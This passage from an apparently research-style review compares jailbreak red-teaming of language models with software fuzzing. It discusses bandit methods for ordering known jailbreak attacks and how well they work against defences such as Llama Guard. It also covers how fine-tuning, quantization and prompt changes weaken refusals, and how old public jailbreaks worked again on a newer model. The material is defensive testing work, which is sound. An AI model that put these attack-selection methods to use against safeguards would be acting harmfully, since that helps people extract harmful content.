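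Those totals look too low, though. The judge had 8 billion parameters and read about 2,000 tokens per response, which by the study's own formula comes to 32 trillion operations per call. If that is right, judging uses most of the compute, and the attack that needs the least compute is usually the one that makes the fewest calls. This is a reason to use target calls as the unit.

A developer testing its own system can add up what it spends, so it avoids the difficulty of measuring FLOPs on a closed model. Target calls are still a convenient stand-in for total cost as long as the attacker model is cheap. In He and colleagues' test on newer models, TAP made about 50 attacker calls per request, with a limit of 20 target calls. If an attacker call costs a tenth as much as a target call, the attacker calls add the equivalent of about 5 target calls. If the two cost the same, they add about 50,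 and a request with a nominal budget of 20 calls costs up to about 70. Neither FLOPs nor target calls include the time people spend writing templates.

### Choosing the order of known attacks

A quick check can run only some of the known attacks, so the order in which it tries them matters. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studied this with the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues had rebuilt from published papers. The tester tried up to five different attacks on each request and moved on after the first success. The attacks' past success rates came from 50 requests that were not in the test.

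The study compared four ways of choosing the order:

- **Past success.** The tester sorts the attacks once by their past success rates and uses the same order for every request.
- **Past success with a model's ranking.** GPT-4o reads the request, the past success rates and short descriptions of the target and the attacks, then ranks the attacks for that request.
- **Thompson sampling.** The order starts from past success and shifts as results come in.
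- **A model's ranking with feedback.** GPT-4o ranks the attacks as before, and each one then moves up or down according to its results so far. The adjustment is gentle: twenty failures in a row lower an attack by about three places.

#### Thompson sampling with two attacks

Thompson sampling is one solution to the multi-armed bandit problem. In this problem, a gambler faces several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown odds and has to split a limited number of plays between finding out which machine pays best and playing it. In red-teaming, each attack corresponds to a machine.

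*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) describes two other solutions. One usually picks the attack that has worked best so far and occasionally picks one at random. The other favours attacks that have been tried only a few times, because their true success rates might be higher than their results so far. Thompson sampling has a similar effect. It randomly draws a plausible success rate for each attack and tries the attack with the highest draw first.

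Suppose that attack A worked on 80% of past requests and attack B on 20%. The scheduling study gives each attack a starting count of successes and failures:

successes = 5p + 1, failures = 5(1 − p) + 1

where p is the past success rate. A starts with 5 successes and 2 failures, and B with 2 successes and 5 failures. The whole of an attack's history therefore counts as only five tries, plus one success and one failure so that neither count starts at zero.

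Before each request, the tester draws a success rate for each attack from a Beta distribution with these counts as its parameters. A's draws average about 71% and B's about 29%, so A usually goes first, but B does about 4% of the time. The tester tries the attacks from highest draw to lowest until one succeeds, then adds each result to that attack's counts. Untried attacks keep their old counts.

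Now the developer adds a filter that stops A but not B. Suppose A happens to go first on the next three requests and fails each time, after which B succeeds.

| Requests completed | A: successes, failures | B: successes, failures | Chance that B goes first next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 2 | 2, 5 | 4% |
| 1 | 5, 3 | 3, 5 | 14% |
| 2 | 5, 4 | 4, 5 | 31% |
| 3 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 50% |

After three requests, attacks A and B are tied, and B will soon lead. A tester with a fixed order would keep trying A first. With two attacks, this wastes only one call per request, but with 30 attacks and five tries, the tester may never try an attack that works.

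This adjustment is slower when an attack's history gets more weight. If that history counted as 50 tries instead of five, A and B would be tied only after 30 such requests.

### When a defence changes

The study tested all four methods on GPT-5.2, first with no added defence and then with each of three defences. Backtranslation tries to reconstruct the intent behind a prompt, SmoothLLM checks whether the response holds up when the prompt changes slightly, and Llama Guard is a filter that detects harmful text. The table gives the share of 100 requests for which at least one of five tries succeeded.

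| Ordering | No added defence | Backtranslation | SmoothLLM | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past success | 77.0% | 62.0% | 51.0% | 19.0% |
| Past success with a model's ranking | 79.0% | 67.0% | 54.0% | 28.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 77.6% | 62.2% | 54.8% | 25.4% |
| A model's ranking with feedback | 79.8% | 67.0% | 55.0% | 34.6% |

When no new defence was added, ordering attacks by past success worked nearly as well as any more elaborate method. With Llama Guard added, the success rate of that ordering fell from 77% to 19%. Much of the fall was probably due to Llama Guard blocking attacks, since even the best ordering reached only 34.6%. But a developer who relied on the old ordering would have thought the system considerably safer than it was.

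The attack with the best past record dropped out of the top ten, while the one previously ranked seventh became the most effective. A red team that can try only five attacks, and always tries them in order of past record, would miss it.

With Llama Guard in place, each GPT-4o ranking used about 11,800 tokens, more than the roughly 10,700 that the attacks themselves used. About 90% of the ranking model's input was cached, and providers usually bill cached input at a discount. Thompson sampling needs no ranking model, so it may be better value for a check that runs 40 times a month.

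Feedback can also make up for a lack of past success rates. With no such rates for GPT-5.2 and no added defence, trying attacks in a random order succeeded on 19% of requests within five tries, while Thompson sampling succeeded on 64%. But Thompson sampling's results depend on which requests come first. Across five sequences of the same requests, its success rate varied by 2 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model and defence. A developer comparing two versions should run the requests in several sequences, because an unlucky sequence could look like a regression.

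Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, tested bandit methods at a larger scale, with 70 known attacks on 15 open models. The methods learned from about 9,000 requests, trying one attack on each, while a full comparison would have taken more than 600,000 calls. With one try per request, Thompson sampling then succeeded on 49% of new requests to gpt-oss-20b, compared with 6% for an attack that was among the best on most other models. The overall success rates overstate the attacks' effect, because the 15 models gave harmful answers to about 44% of the requests even without an attack. The difference on gpt-oss-20b still shows that a ranking of attacks from one model can be nearly useless on another.

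Some attack rankings carry over from one model to another. Shukla and colleagues trained a different bandit method on one Gemma 3 model and used its choices on another with about twice as many parameters. Those choices succeeded on 87% of requests, within about two points of the rate when the method was trained directly on the larger model. A developer who moves to a larger model from the same family may therefore be able to keep the same ranking for a while.

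An attack method that learns which styles work can do worse in its early attempts and better later. Ziakas and colleagues' method chooses among ten styles of model-written attack. On GPT-4o, the version that favours little-tried styles succeeded on 29.8% of requests at the first attempt, compared with 48.2% for a rival method. After ten attempts, its success rate was 93.3% and the rival's was 82.4%. These rates come from searching responses for refusal phrases, a lenient test that can count harmless answers as successes, so the reversal is more informative than the absolute figures. The method also records which styles worked best on each model, which could help people decide where to start a campaign.

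### What this means for the two kinds of test

For a quick check, the sensible default is to try attacks in order of past success and to relearn the order whenever a defence changes. A new filter counts as a change, and a new system prompt or round of refusal training probably does too, although the scheduling study tested only defences added to an unchanged model. The developer should relearn the order before interpreting a lower success rate, because the drop could come from a stale order rather than a stronger defence.

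Relearning the order can take a small share of the calls. Running 30 attacks on 50 requests takes 1,500 tries, or 12% of a 12,500-call check if each try uses one call. Model-written attacks often use several calls per try, which would raise that share. The developer could instead start Thompson sampling from the old success rates and update the order during the check.

The scheduling study is little help in planning a deep campaign. Five tries are too few to show whether an attack would succeed on the fiftieth, and a fixed library contains only attacks that somebody has already published. He et al. used 100 calls per request, which is still far fewer than the 10,000 in the Best-of-N experiments. Fixed templates run out long before that point, so the useful attacks at that scale are those that can keep producing new attempts. Resampling does this cheaply within one kind of attack, but finding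 a new kind takes people or a capable attacker model.

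## What software fuzzing research found about short and long runs

Fuzzing researchers have compared short and long runs for years, with far more data than red-teamers have. Much of that data comes from OSS-Fuzz, a free service that Google launched in 2016 to fuzz widely used open-source software. It covers more than 1,000 projects and, according to *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026), has helped developers find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs.

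OSS-Fuzz already combines frequent checks with a longer search. It fuzzes the current version of each project day after day, and a companion tool, CIFuzz, runs after each commit, the set of edits that a programmer saves together. According to *Not In My Git Yard* (2026), CIFuzz builds the program, fuzzes it for about ten minutes and records any crashes. Fuzzers usually start from a corpus, a stored collection of inputs that reached different parts of the program in earlier runs, so each run can build on the last.

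### Why each new bug costs more than the last

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time, to learn how much more a tester finds with more machines. Finding the same bugs in half the time takes twice as many machines, but finding more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines. If one extra bug takes twice as many machines, two extra bugs take four times as many and five take 32 times as many.

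Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by rescaling their records, so that a discovery after an hour on one machine counts as a discovery after half an hour on two. This assumes that the machines share every useful input instantly. Real machines lose some time to coordination, so making the same discoveries in the same time probably takes more machines than the simulation suggests.

Collecting cards works in a similar way. Suppose a collector buys cards one at a time and needs five more for a set. One of the five turns up in 1 purchase out of 10, the next in 1 out of 100, and so on down to 1 out of 100,000. All other purchases are duplicates. On average, the collector has 1.7 of the five after 100 purchases, 2.7 after 1,000 and 3.7 after 10,000. Buying ten times as fast reaches each of these totals in a tenth of the time. But each additional card still takes about ten times as many purchases,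 because the missing cards are the rare ones.

Repeated jailbreak attempts succeed less often over time for the same reason, since the requests still unbroken are the hard ones. If red-teaming campaigns follow the same law as fuzzing, going from 2,000,000 calls to 4,000,000 would add about as many findings as going from 1,000,000 to 2,000,000, but would take twice as many additional calls. Finding a known weakness again takes far fewer calls, which favours using the quick check for that. The law describes a program that stays the same, but a change can introduce new bugs that are easy to find.

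### Where the bugs come from

Zhu and Böhme (2021), in *Regression Greybox Fuzzing*, found that 77% of about 23,000 bug reports from the OSS-Fuzz service were regressions, meaning bugs introduced by a particular code change. When a project joins the service, fuzzers usually report two or three bugs a day at first. Once developers have fixed most of those, reports continue at a steady three or four a week. If the code didn't change, reports should tail off as the remaining bugs became harder to find, so Zhu and Böhme conclude that code changes keep introducing new bugs. A project's first reported bug has a 20% chance of being a regression, but after a few hundred reports the chance is 92%.

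These figures cover only the bugs that fuzzers found. They leave out any old bug that no fuzzer has reached in five years, so changes may well cause fewer than 77% of all bugs.

The same pattern appears in the results of individual sessions. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.12 million short fuzzing sessions on 878 projects. Fuzzing detected a bug in 36% of projects in their first session after joining OSS-Fuzz. The share fell to 20% in the second session and below 5% by the 26th, then stayed near a median of about 2.2% for more than 2,000 sessions. Shirai and colleagues recommend longer runs early on and after large changes, instead of the fixed length that current services use.

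If red-teaming follows the same pattern, a developer's first campaign will be its most productive. How much each later campaign finds will depend mainly on how much the system has changed since the previous one.

#### How long bugs last

Ding and Le Goues, in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, studied 23,907 bugs in 316 projects. The median time from the introduction of a bug to its detection was 5 days, and developers took a median of 5.3 days to fix one. Discoveries often came in bursts separated by long quiet periods, so a tester who ends a campaign as soon as discoveries stop may quit just before the next burst.

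The median detection time is a poor guide to total exposure time. *Effectiveness and Scalability of Fuzzing Techniques in CI/CD Pipelines* (Klooster, Turkmen and colleagues, 2022) cites Zhu and Böhme's finding that regressions took 68 days to detect on average, with a median of 5 days. The faster half of the bugs lasted at most 5 days each, so they contributed at most 2.5 days to the average. The slower half therefore accounted for at least 96% of the total time that regressions went undetected. A developer who already catches easy weaknesses within days gains much more from finding the slow ones sooner than from catching the easy ones within hours.

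*Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) cites an OSS-Fuzz study in which the median bug lasted 324 days from introduction to fix, although developers usually fixed bugs within about two days of detection. This is hard to reconcile with Ding and Le Goues's median of 5 days. Part of the gap may come from how each study dates a bug. OSS-Fuzz narrows a bug's introduction to a range of commits, and Ding and Le Goues use the end of that range, which gives the shortest possible detection time. That alone seems unlikely to explain so large a difference.

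### What a short run catches

Klooster and colleagues tested different run lengths on nine open-source libraries. They used a benchmark that puts known bugs back into the code, so they could tell which ones the fuzzers missed. Three fuzzers ran together on each library and shared a corpus. The runs lasted from 5 minutes to 8 hours and used more than a CPU-year in total.

Longer runs increased the number of bugs detected in only five of the nine libraries. The largest increase in bugs triggered was in the audio library libsndfile, where running the fuzzers 32 times as long only doubled the number. In another library, the fuzzers found none of the four bugs at any run length. Klooster and colleagues recommend runs of about 15 minutes on each commit and occasional 8-hour runs on the current version, ideally overnight.

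That advice implies a rough division of machine time. Klooster and colleagues cite a median of about 21 commits a day for open-source projects. At that rate, the short runs would take 5.25 hours a day, which is 40% of the total machine time if there is also an 8-hour run every night. At two changes a day, as in the running example, the short runs would take only 6%. The right split depends heavily on how often the system changes, even if the two run lengths stay the same.

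The experiment has a serious weakness as a test of short runs. Klooster and colleagues repeated each run ten times to simulate ten commits, but those commits contained no code changes. Each repetition started with the corpus from the previous ones, so by the end of the tenth 15-minute run the fuzzers had spent two and a half hours on the same code and bugs. A real regression is introduced by a particular commit, and the check on that commit is a single short run. Klooster and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter because ordinary fuzzers do not aim at changed code. But they measured how well repeated short runs find old bugs, so their results don't show how often one short run catches a new bug.

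#### A test with real regressions

In *Shifting Fuzzing Left in Software Workflows*, Wolff, Shariffdeen and colleagues used real code changes. They chose ten bugs from OSS-Fuzz, each in a different project, and identified the commit that introduced each one. They then tested six fuzzers, running each one 20 times per bug on the programs it worked with. They based the time limits on their survey of 44 software practitioners. Most would not wait more than 5 minutes for a test on their own machine, and only 7 would let an automated check run for more than an hour.

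The fuzzers found five of the ten bugs within 5 minutes and six within an hour. Inputs already in the corpus triggered three of the first five, so those needed no search. Fuzzing therefore added two bugs in the first 5 minutes and one more in the other 55, and the best fuzzer found that last bug in only a quarter of its trials. With the longer limit, the fuzzers also found some of the earlier bugs more reliably.

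Corpus quality mattered a great deal. For each program, Wolff and colleagues ran two fuzzers for two weeks each on the version before the bug appeared, and kept the inputs that reached different parts of the code. They compared this corpus with the project's own test files. The table shows how often AFL, one of the six fuzzers, found the three bugs that needed a search.

| Program | 5 minutes, project's test files | 5 minutes, built-up corpus | 1 hour, project's test files | 1 hour, built-up corpus |
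|---|---|---|---|---|
| haproxy | 0% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| openvswitch | 5% | 60% | 55% | 100% |
| zstd | 0% | 0% | 5% | 25% |

Five minutes of fuzzing with the built-up corpus did about as well on the first two programs as an hour without it, even though the long runs that built the corpus had ended before these bugs existed. Four weeks of fuzzing uses as much machine time as about 8,000 five-minute runs, so building the corpus is worthwhile only if many later checks can use it. A developer who judges a long campaign only by the weaknesses it finds will undervalue it, because it can also improve later checks.

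Ten bugs are a small sample, so finding five of them is consistent with a true success rate from about 20% to 80%. OSS-Fuzz had already found all ten, so the sample leaves out any bugs too difficult for fuzzing to find.

### Spending more time on some changes than on others

Testers don't have to give every change equal attention, and Klooster and colleagues looked for changes that a fuzzer could ignore. A library usually has several fuzz targets, small programs that each pass the fuzzer's inputs to one part of the code. The researchers compiled the targets before and after each commit and compared their checksums, short codes that differ if the files differ. If a target's checksum stays the same, the commit cannot have introduced a bug into it.

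On average, 55% of the targets in seven libraries were unchanged, with individual libraries ranging from 20% to 64%. Comparing checksums didn't work for the other two libraries because their build process wrote version information, such as the time of compilation, into every file, so no two checksums matched.

In the running example, savings on this scale would allow more frequent campaigns. At 12,500 calls per check, the developer can run a campaign every four months. If 22 of the 40 monthly changes needed no check, the other 18 would use 225,000 calls, and the developer could run a campaign about every 2.6 months.

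Klooster and colleagues point out, however, that a fuzzer may need several runs to find a bug in a recently changed target, so skipping that target after the next commit removes one chance to find it. They rely on the overnight runs, which cover every target, to catch what the short runs miss.

#### Aiming at the changed code

Another way to save time is to point the fuzzer at the code that changed. The fuzzer AFLGo calculates how far each part of the program is from the change and favours inputs that come close to it. In *Effective Fuzzing within CI/CD Pipelines (Registered Report)*, Sharma, Cadar and Metzman (2024) found that this calculation took 34 minutes on a program of about 570,000 lines, too long for a ten-minute check.

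Their own variant, PaZZER, measures distances between functions and ignores the paths inside each one. This cut the calculation to about 2.5 minutes. In a separate test, updating the distances from the program's previous version instead of recalculating them all cut it to 14 seconds.

PaZZER's simpler distances seem to guide the search slightly less well than AFLGo's. On all four test programs, PaZZER fuzzed for longer than AFLGo before reaching a known crash. It still finished sooner overall because it started fuzzing sooner, taking 7 minutes on the largest program compared with AFLGo's 38. These results are preliminary, and Sharma and colleagues aimed both fuzzers at code involved in known crashes, which is information a tester wouldn't have for an ordinary commit.

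In Wolff and colleagues' experiment, fuzzers designed for changed code did not clearly outperform general-purpose ones. One of the specialised fuzzers took about ten times as long as the general-purpose AFL to prepare a program for testing. Kato and colleagues cite a better result for the Linux kernel, where favouring risky changes improved a fuzzer's time to expose bugs by 61% over a standard one.

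In a quick check, time spent choosing what to test leaves less time for testing. Red-teamers face this problem too, as shown by the number of tokens used for GPT-4o's attack rankings.

#### Predicting risky days

Kato and colleagues tried to predict which days' code changes need extra fuzzing. Their system, RAISE, uses 88 measurements of a day's changes and test coverage to estimate whether a project introduced a vulnerability that day. The most useful measurement was the share of new or edited lines that regular fuzzing had executed. The data covered 15,210 days of work on 15 projects. A known vulnerability entered the code on 347 of those days, or about one in 44. Given one of those 347 days and one day when none did, the best model would rate the first as riskier about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

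The researchers then used 968 vulnerabilities to simulate several rules for assigning extra sessions to the days the model flagged. A rule based on the typical number of sessions needed in the past used 172 extra sessions per vulnerability found, while a rule based on the number of lines changed used 92. The size of a change therefore seems to be a useful guide to how long to test it, at least in conventional software.

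Even the better rule needed many sessions. When only one day in 44 is dangerous, most of the days that a model this accurate flags will be harmless. The proportion of dangerous days may be even lower in other projects, because Kato and colleagues included only projects with at least ten vulnerable days.

### Broad and deep search by human teams

Human testers also have to decide how long to stay with one target. In *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, Nosco, Marrero and colleagues studied this in an experiment with 12 people from US Cyber Command. Two teams of six looked for bugs in an old version of OpenWrt, an operating system for routers.

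For about four days, one team searched depth-first, concentrating on two programs that accept network connections by default. The other team searched breadth-first and could choose from about 1,000 programs. Its less experienced members did the simplest useful work on each one, gave up when it became difficult, and left notes for someone more skilled. The teams then swapped strategies. Afterwards, the researchers ran every fuzz target the teams had written in three 24-hour trials.

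| Team | Strategy | Fuzz targets written | Bugs found in the three trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Depth-first | 8 | 3, 2, 3 |
| A | Breadth-first | 42 | 31, 23, 40 |
| B | Breadth-first | 61 | 42, 49, 40 |
| B | Depth-first | 12 | 4, 4, 4 |

The breadth-first searches produced about five times as many fuzz targets as the depth-first searches, and each target found roughly twice as many bugs. They also found several errors that let a program write outside its allotted memory, a serious type that the depth-first searches did not find. The difference between the strategies was statistically significant when Nosco and colleagues combined the teams' results, but not within either team alone.

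A thousand programs contain more bugs than two, and the two were harder than average to analyse. Nosco and colleagues acknowledge this but see it as part of the case for breadth, since real systems offer many places to look. Their argument is reasonable if the aim is to find as many bugs as possible, but weaker if some bugs matter much more than others. A flaw in a program that accepts network connections may be worth more to an attacker than several in a rarely used package.

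Both strategies had the same amount of time, so the experiment does not show whether short or long campaigns are better. It does suggest that a red team could begin a long campaign by briefly searching every tool, interface and category of harm before anyone spends a week on one of them.

### How well the findings apply to red-teaming

The value of stored inputs is probably the finding that applies best to red teaming. A red team's replay set serves some of the same purposes as a fuzzer's corpus, but a corpus is broader. It also includes inputs that reached new code without causing a crash, and these were valuable starting points in Wolff and colleagues' experiment. A red team that keeps only its successful attacks loses the near misses, such as prompts that drew out part of a harmful answer. Some of those might succeed against the model's next version if slightly changed.

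The recommended run lengths, such as 15 minutes, don't show how many calls a quick check of a language model needs. Böhme and Falk selected OSS-Fuzz programs that could process more than 1,000 inputs a second. At 1,000 inputs a second, a 15-minute run tries 900,000 inputs, nearly as many as the monthly budget of target calls in the running example. The example's quick check of 12,500 calls would take 12.5 seconds. The two counts aren't equivalent, because a well-written prompt is much more likely to succeed than a random alteration to a file.

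#### Crashes and judges

Successful fuzzing is usually easy to detect because the program crashes. Testers often add sanitizers, tools that stop the program when it makes certain hidden errors, such as reading memory it shouldn't. But a red team depends on a judge's interpretation of text, and the judge's false alarms add up over thousands of failed attacks.

The contrast is a matter of degree. In Wolff and colleagues' survey, 10 of the 19 experienced users who answered the question said fuzzers' bug reports were mostly irrelevant or a mix of relevant and irrelevant. These users could at least rerun the input and watch what the program did.

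Rerunning an attack on a language model is less conclusive than rerunning a saved input on ordinary software, though some software bugs are also hard to reproduce. Ding and Le Goues classed 13% of the OSS-Fuzz bugs as flaky, meaning that the saved input did not reliably reproduce the failure. Developers had left 86% of the flaky bugs unfixed, compared with 12% of the others. OSS-Fuzz usually ignores a failure it cannot reproduce, unless the failure keeps happening.

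By that standard, the Best-of-N jailbreaks were very flaky, since a successful prompt usually failed when resent. A red team can't dismiss a weakness for being flaky, because an attacker can keep trying. It has to measure how often an attack works, which takes several calls where a fuzzer might need one.

#### Coverage

Even when a fuzzer finds no bug, it can measure its progress by code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests have run. Coverage can also help a tester judge whether a session was productive. Shirai and colleagues found that coverage changed in about 80% of the sessions that detected a bug but in only 39% of the others. Some of those changes were decreases, probably because developers had added code that the fuzzer could not yet reach.

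Language models have no settled equivalent of code coverage. A model runs largely the same code whatever the prompt, so a few prompts would bring its code coverage close to the maximum while revealing almost nothing about its weaknesses. A red team can count the types of attack, harm and tool it has tried. These counts help it spot neglected areas, but they only measure progress through a list that people wrote, which omits any type of attack nobody has thought of.

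A fuzzing team can at least see which code its tests never ran. Without a good measure of coverage, it is harder to build a broad corpus, steer a search towards unexplored behaviour or interpret a campaign that finds nothing.

#### Which changes a red team can skip

The checksum method works because many commits leave part of a program unchanged. Some changes to AI systems also affect only part of the system. If a developer adds a tool to one product, other products that use the same model stay the same. If only a filter on the model's output changes, the tester can run the new filter over stored responses without making any target calls, although testing new attacks designed to get past that filter would still require new calls.

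Even a brief round of training can alter weights that the model uses in every response, so a small change made for one purpose may affect its behaviour on unrelated requests. A new system prompt can also influence every conversation in which it appears. The number of edited lines, which helped Kato and colleagues decide how long to fuzz, may be a poor guide here, since one added sentence could matter more than a page of rewording. A developer has no checksum to show that an old test result still holds after these changes, so has to run at least some adversarial tests even when the change looks harmless.

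## How safety regressions arise between deep campaigns

If each quick check uses 12,500 calls, the developer in the running example makes 160 changes between deep campaigns. Any of them could cause a regression, and the type of change partly determines which tests can reveal it.

### Further training

Developers usually train a model in several stages after it has learned from raw text, each with its own goal. A stage that rewards something other than refusing harmful requests can weaken refusals the model learned earlier.

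Ehghaghi and colleagues measured this in Tulu 3, a family of open models with 8 billion parameters whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The base model has learned only from raw text. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers produces the first aligned version, meaning one that follows instructions and refuses most harmful requests. Preference optimisation then trains the model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. The last stage rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

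The researchers ran three attacks on each version: one with templates drawn at random from a set of eight, one written by a model, and one guided by the target's internal gradients. Each attack had up to ten steps on each of 200 HarmBench requests, and they repeated everything with ten random seeds. They measured effort in trillions of floating-point operations (TFLOPs).

| Tulu 3 version | Templates: TFLOPs to reach 50% success | Templates: success within 10 steps | Model-written: success within 10 steps | Gradient: success within 10 steps |
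|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 52.4 | 50% | 42% | 31% |
| After preference optimisation | 40.9 | 67% | 75% | 52% |
| Final version | 25.7 | 90% | 79% | 54% |

The first aligned version was the hardest to break, whichever attack was used. Breaking half the requests with templates took about half as much computation on the final version, which developers would normally deploy, as on the first aligned one. The TFLOP totals look too low for the size of the judge, but the success rates don't depend on them.

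The last stage of training raised the template attack's success rate by 23 percentage points, but raised the other two attacks' rates by no more than 4. A developer who tested that stage with only the gradient attack would have seen almost no change.

The results were similar on JailbreakBench, a second collection of 100 requests. Template attacks reached 50% success after 51.8, 37.1 and 27.3 TFLOPs on the three aligned versions, and success within ten steps rose from 51% to 73% and then 88%. The two collections share some requests, so this confirmation is only partly independent.

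Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few adversarial examples and that rewarding correct answers may have made refusals a lower priority. They didn't test either explanation. A developer could have found this regression with ten template attempts at each of 200 requests, which take at most 2,000 target calls, about a sixth of a 12,500-call check.

Safety training can also make a model more vulnerable to some attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version given extra reinforcement learning for safety. With the extra training, the attack success rate within ten steps fell from 98% to 75% for the model-written attack and from 86% to 83% for templates, but rose from 36% to 67% for the gradient attack. They attribute the rise to safety training that covered only natural-language attacks, whereas the gradient attack produces odd strings of text.

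Test length also affected the comparison. Under the model-written attack, the safety-trained version was weaker than the other version at small budgets and became stronger only as the budget grew, so a very short test would have shown a regression instead of the improvement seen in a longer one.

### Fine-tuning for a product

Companies often fine-tune a finished model on their own examples to suit a product, and even harmless examples can weaken its refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models, using five ordinary datasets. They sent each version 288 harmful requests in plain form. In 84 versions, the share of requests that got a harmful answer rose by at least 10 percentage points.

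The type of data mattered most. Datasets of varied instructions and answers weakened refusals in 81 of 90 versions, while maths problems and medical exam questions did so in only 3 of 48. Training runs with the same model and data but different random seeds also differed by up to 26 points, so a good result from one run doesn't guarantee the same from the next.

To find the mechanism, Cao and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained it on each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probe worked as well as before in every version. Just before the reply began, the separation between harmful and harmless requests fell to a median of 38% of its original size in versions with weakened refusals, and 87% in the others. This suggests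 that the models could still recognize harmful requests, but that this had less influence on their replies.

Testers can find this kind of regression without an attack. For two of the datasets, the median rise was 22 points, which a single pass over 100 plain harmful requests would clearly show.

### System prompts, filters and tools

A new instruction in the system prompt can affect unrelated tasks. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an example from April 2026, when the company told its coding assistant to keep most final replies under 100 words. Weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. After users complained about quality, Anthropic ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

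That regression affected code quality, but the same mechanism could easily affect refusals. No developer seems to have published before-and-after figures for a system prompt edit that weakened safety.

A filter can hide weaknesses in the model behind it. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 5% of attacks and a filter blocks 90% of those answers, so that 0.5% of attacks succeed. If an update meant to reduce false alarms lowers the filter's blocking rate to 80%, twice as many attacks succeed even though the model is the same. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, recommend several layers of filters because each can cover gaps in the others. Loosening one layer can therefore expose gaps that nobody knew about. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of a regression caused by a filter update.

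New tools and data sources give an attacker more places to put instructions. Timm and colleagues note that models sometimes treat tool descriptions and results as more authoritative than the user's words. The closest measurement is Anthropic's comparison of Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment and a graphical interface, but it doesn't show how one system changed when it gained a tool.

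### Compression and other serving changes

Developers also change how they run a model. Quantization, for example, stores each weight with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, to save memory and money. The rounding slightly changes weights throughout the model.

Developers who check only the quality of a compressed model's answers can miss a large loss of safety. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested compressed versions of six small models. In nine of these versions, quality stayed about the same or improved while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine were among 11 versions made with two common 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ.

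Compression can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that a 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% for the original. But in a different test, where Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant reply, a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original.

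Kaya then added random errors of the same size to the weights, and their average effect was close to zero. The pattern of rounding errors therefore seems to matter more than their size. Another 4-bit method left both models' behaviour about the same. The number of bits alone is not enough to predict how compression will affect behaviour, so a developer has to test each compressed version. Both studies used models of about 7 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may behave differently.

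Ordinary software faults can also cause regressions. In Anthropic's account, a caching change was supposed to delete a model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, but a bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every later turn. The change passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test, and the bug stayed live for 15 days. A quick check that starts a new session for each attack would miss a fault like this.

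### Old attacks that work again

Some regressions let through attacks that the developer already knew about or had fixed. Replaying stored attacks is the obvious way to catch these regressions.

In May 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI published a case where replaying old jailbreaks would have helped. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sent DeepSeek-V4-Pro harmful requests in plain form, and it refused them all. They then tried a jailbreak written for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media. It worked every time without modification and took about 15 minutes of effort. This may not strictly be a regression, since DeepSeek may never have fixed the weakness in V3.2, but a replay would have revealed it either way. DeepSeek releases its models' weights openly, so it cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

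A different set of attacks gave the opposite impression of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the model gave fewer unsafe responses to attack prompts than to the corresponding plain requests. A replay set should therefore probably include any public jailbreak for the previous version.

OpenAI replays jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, and did so with GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026. Passing such a test is weaker evidence of safety than failing it is of a vulnerability. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly because developers patch the best-known ones, so they wrote new versions that used the same methods.

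#### How well stored attacks carry over

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied how far the same attacks work on closely related models. They built 150 small models from 75 separate runs of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. They then gave every model the same type of safety training and sent it each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

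When two models shared a pretraining run and differed only in the order of their safety training examples, nearly the same prompts worked on both, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.81 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same data. Of 91 attack templates, the same one worked best on both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs.

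The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 93% as often on a model from another training run with the same data. A developer who moves to a newly pretrained model can therefore keep the replay set but should relearn which attacks to try first. Stored attacks may carry over less well in practice, because these models had only a billion parameters and real updates usually change the training data as well as its order.

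None of this shows how often an attack returns after a developer fixes it. Alotaibi and Ahmed noticed that attacks they found on Grok-2 often worked on later Grok models with little adaptation, but didn't measure how often.

#### Random changes in the results

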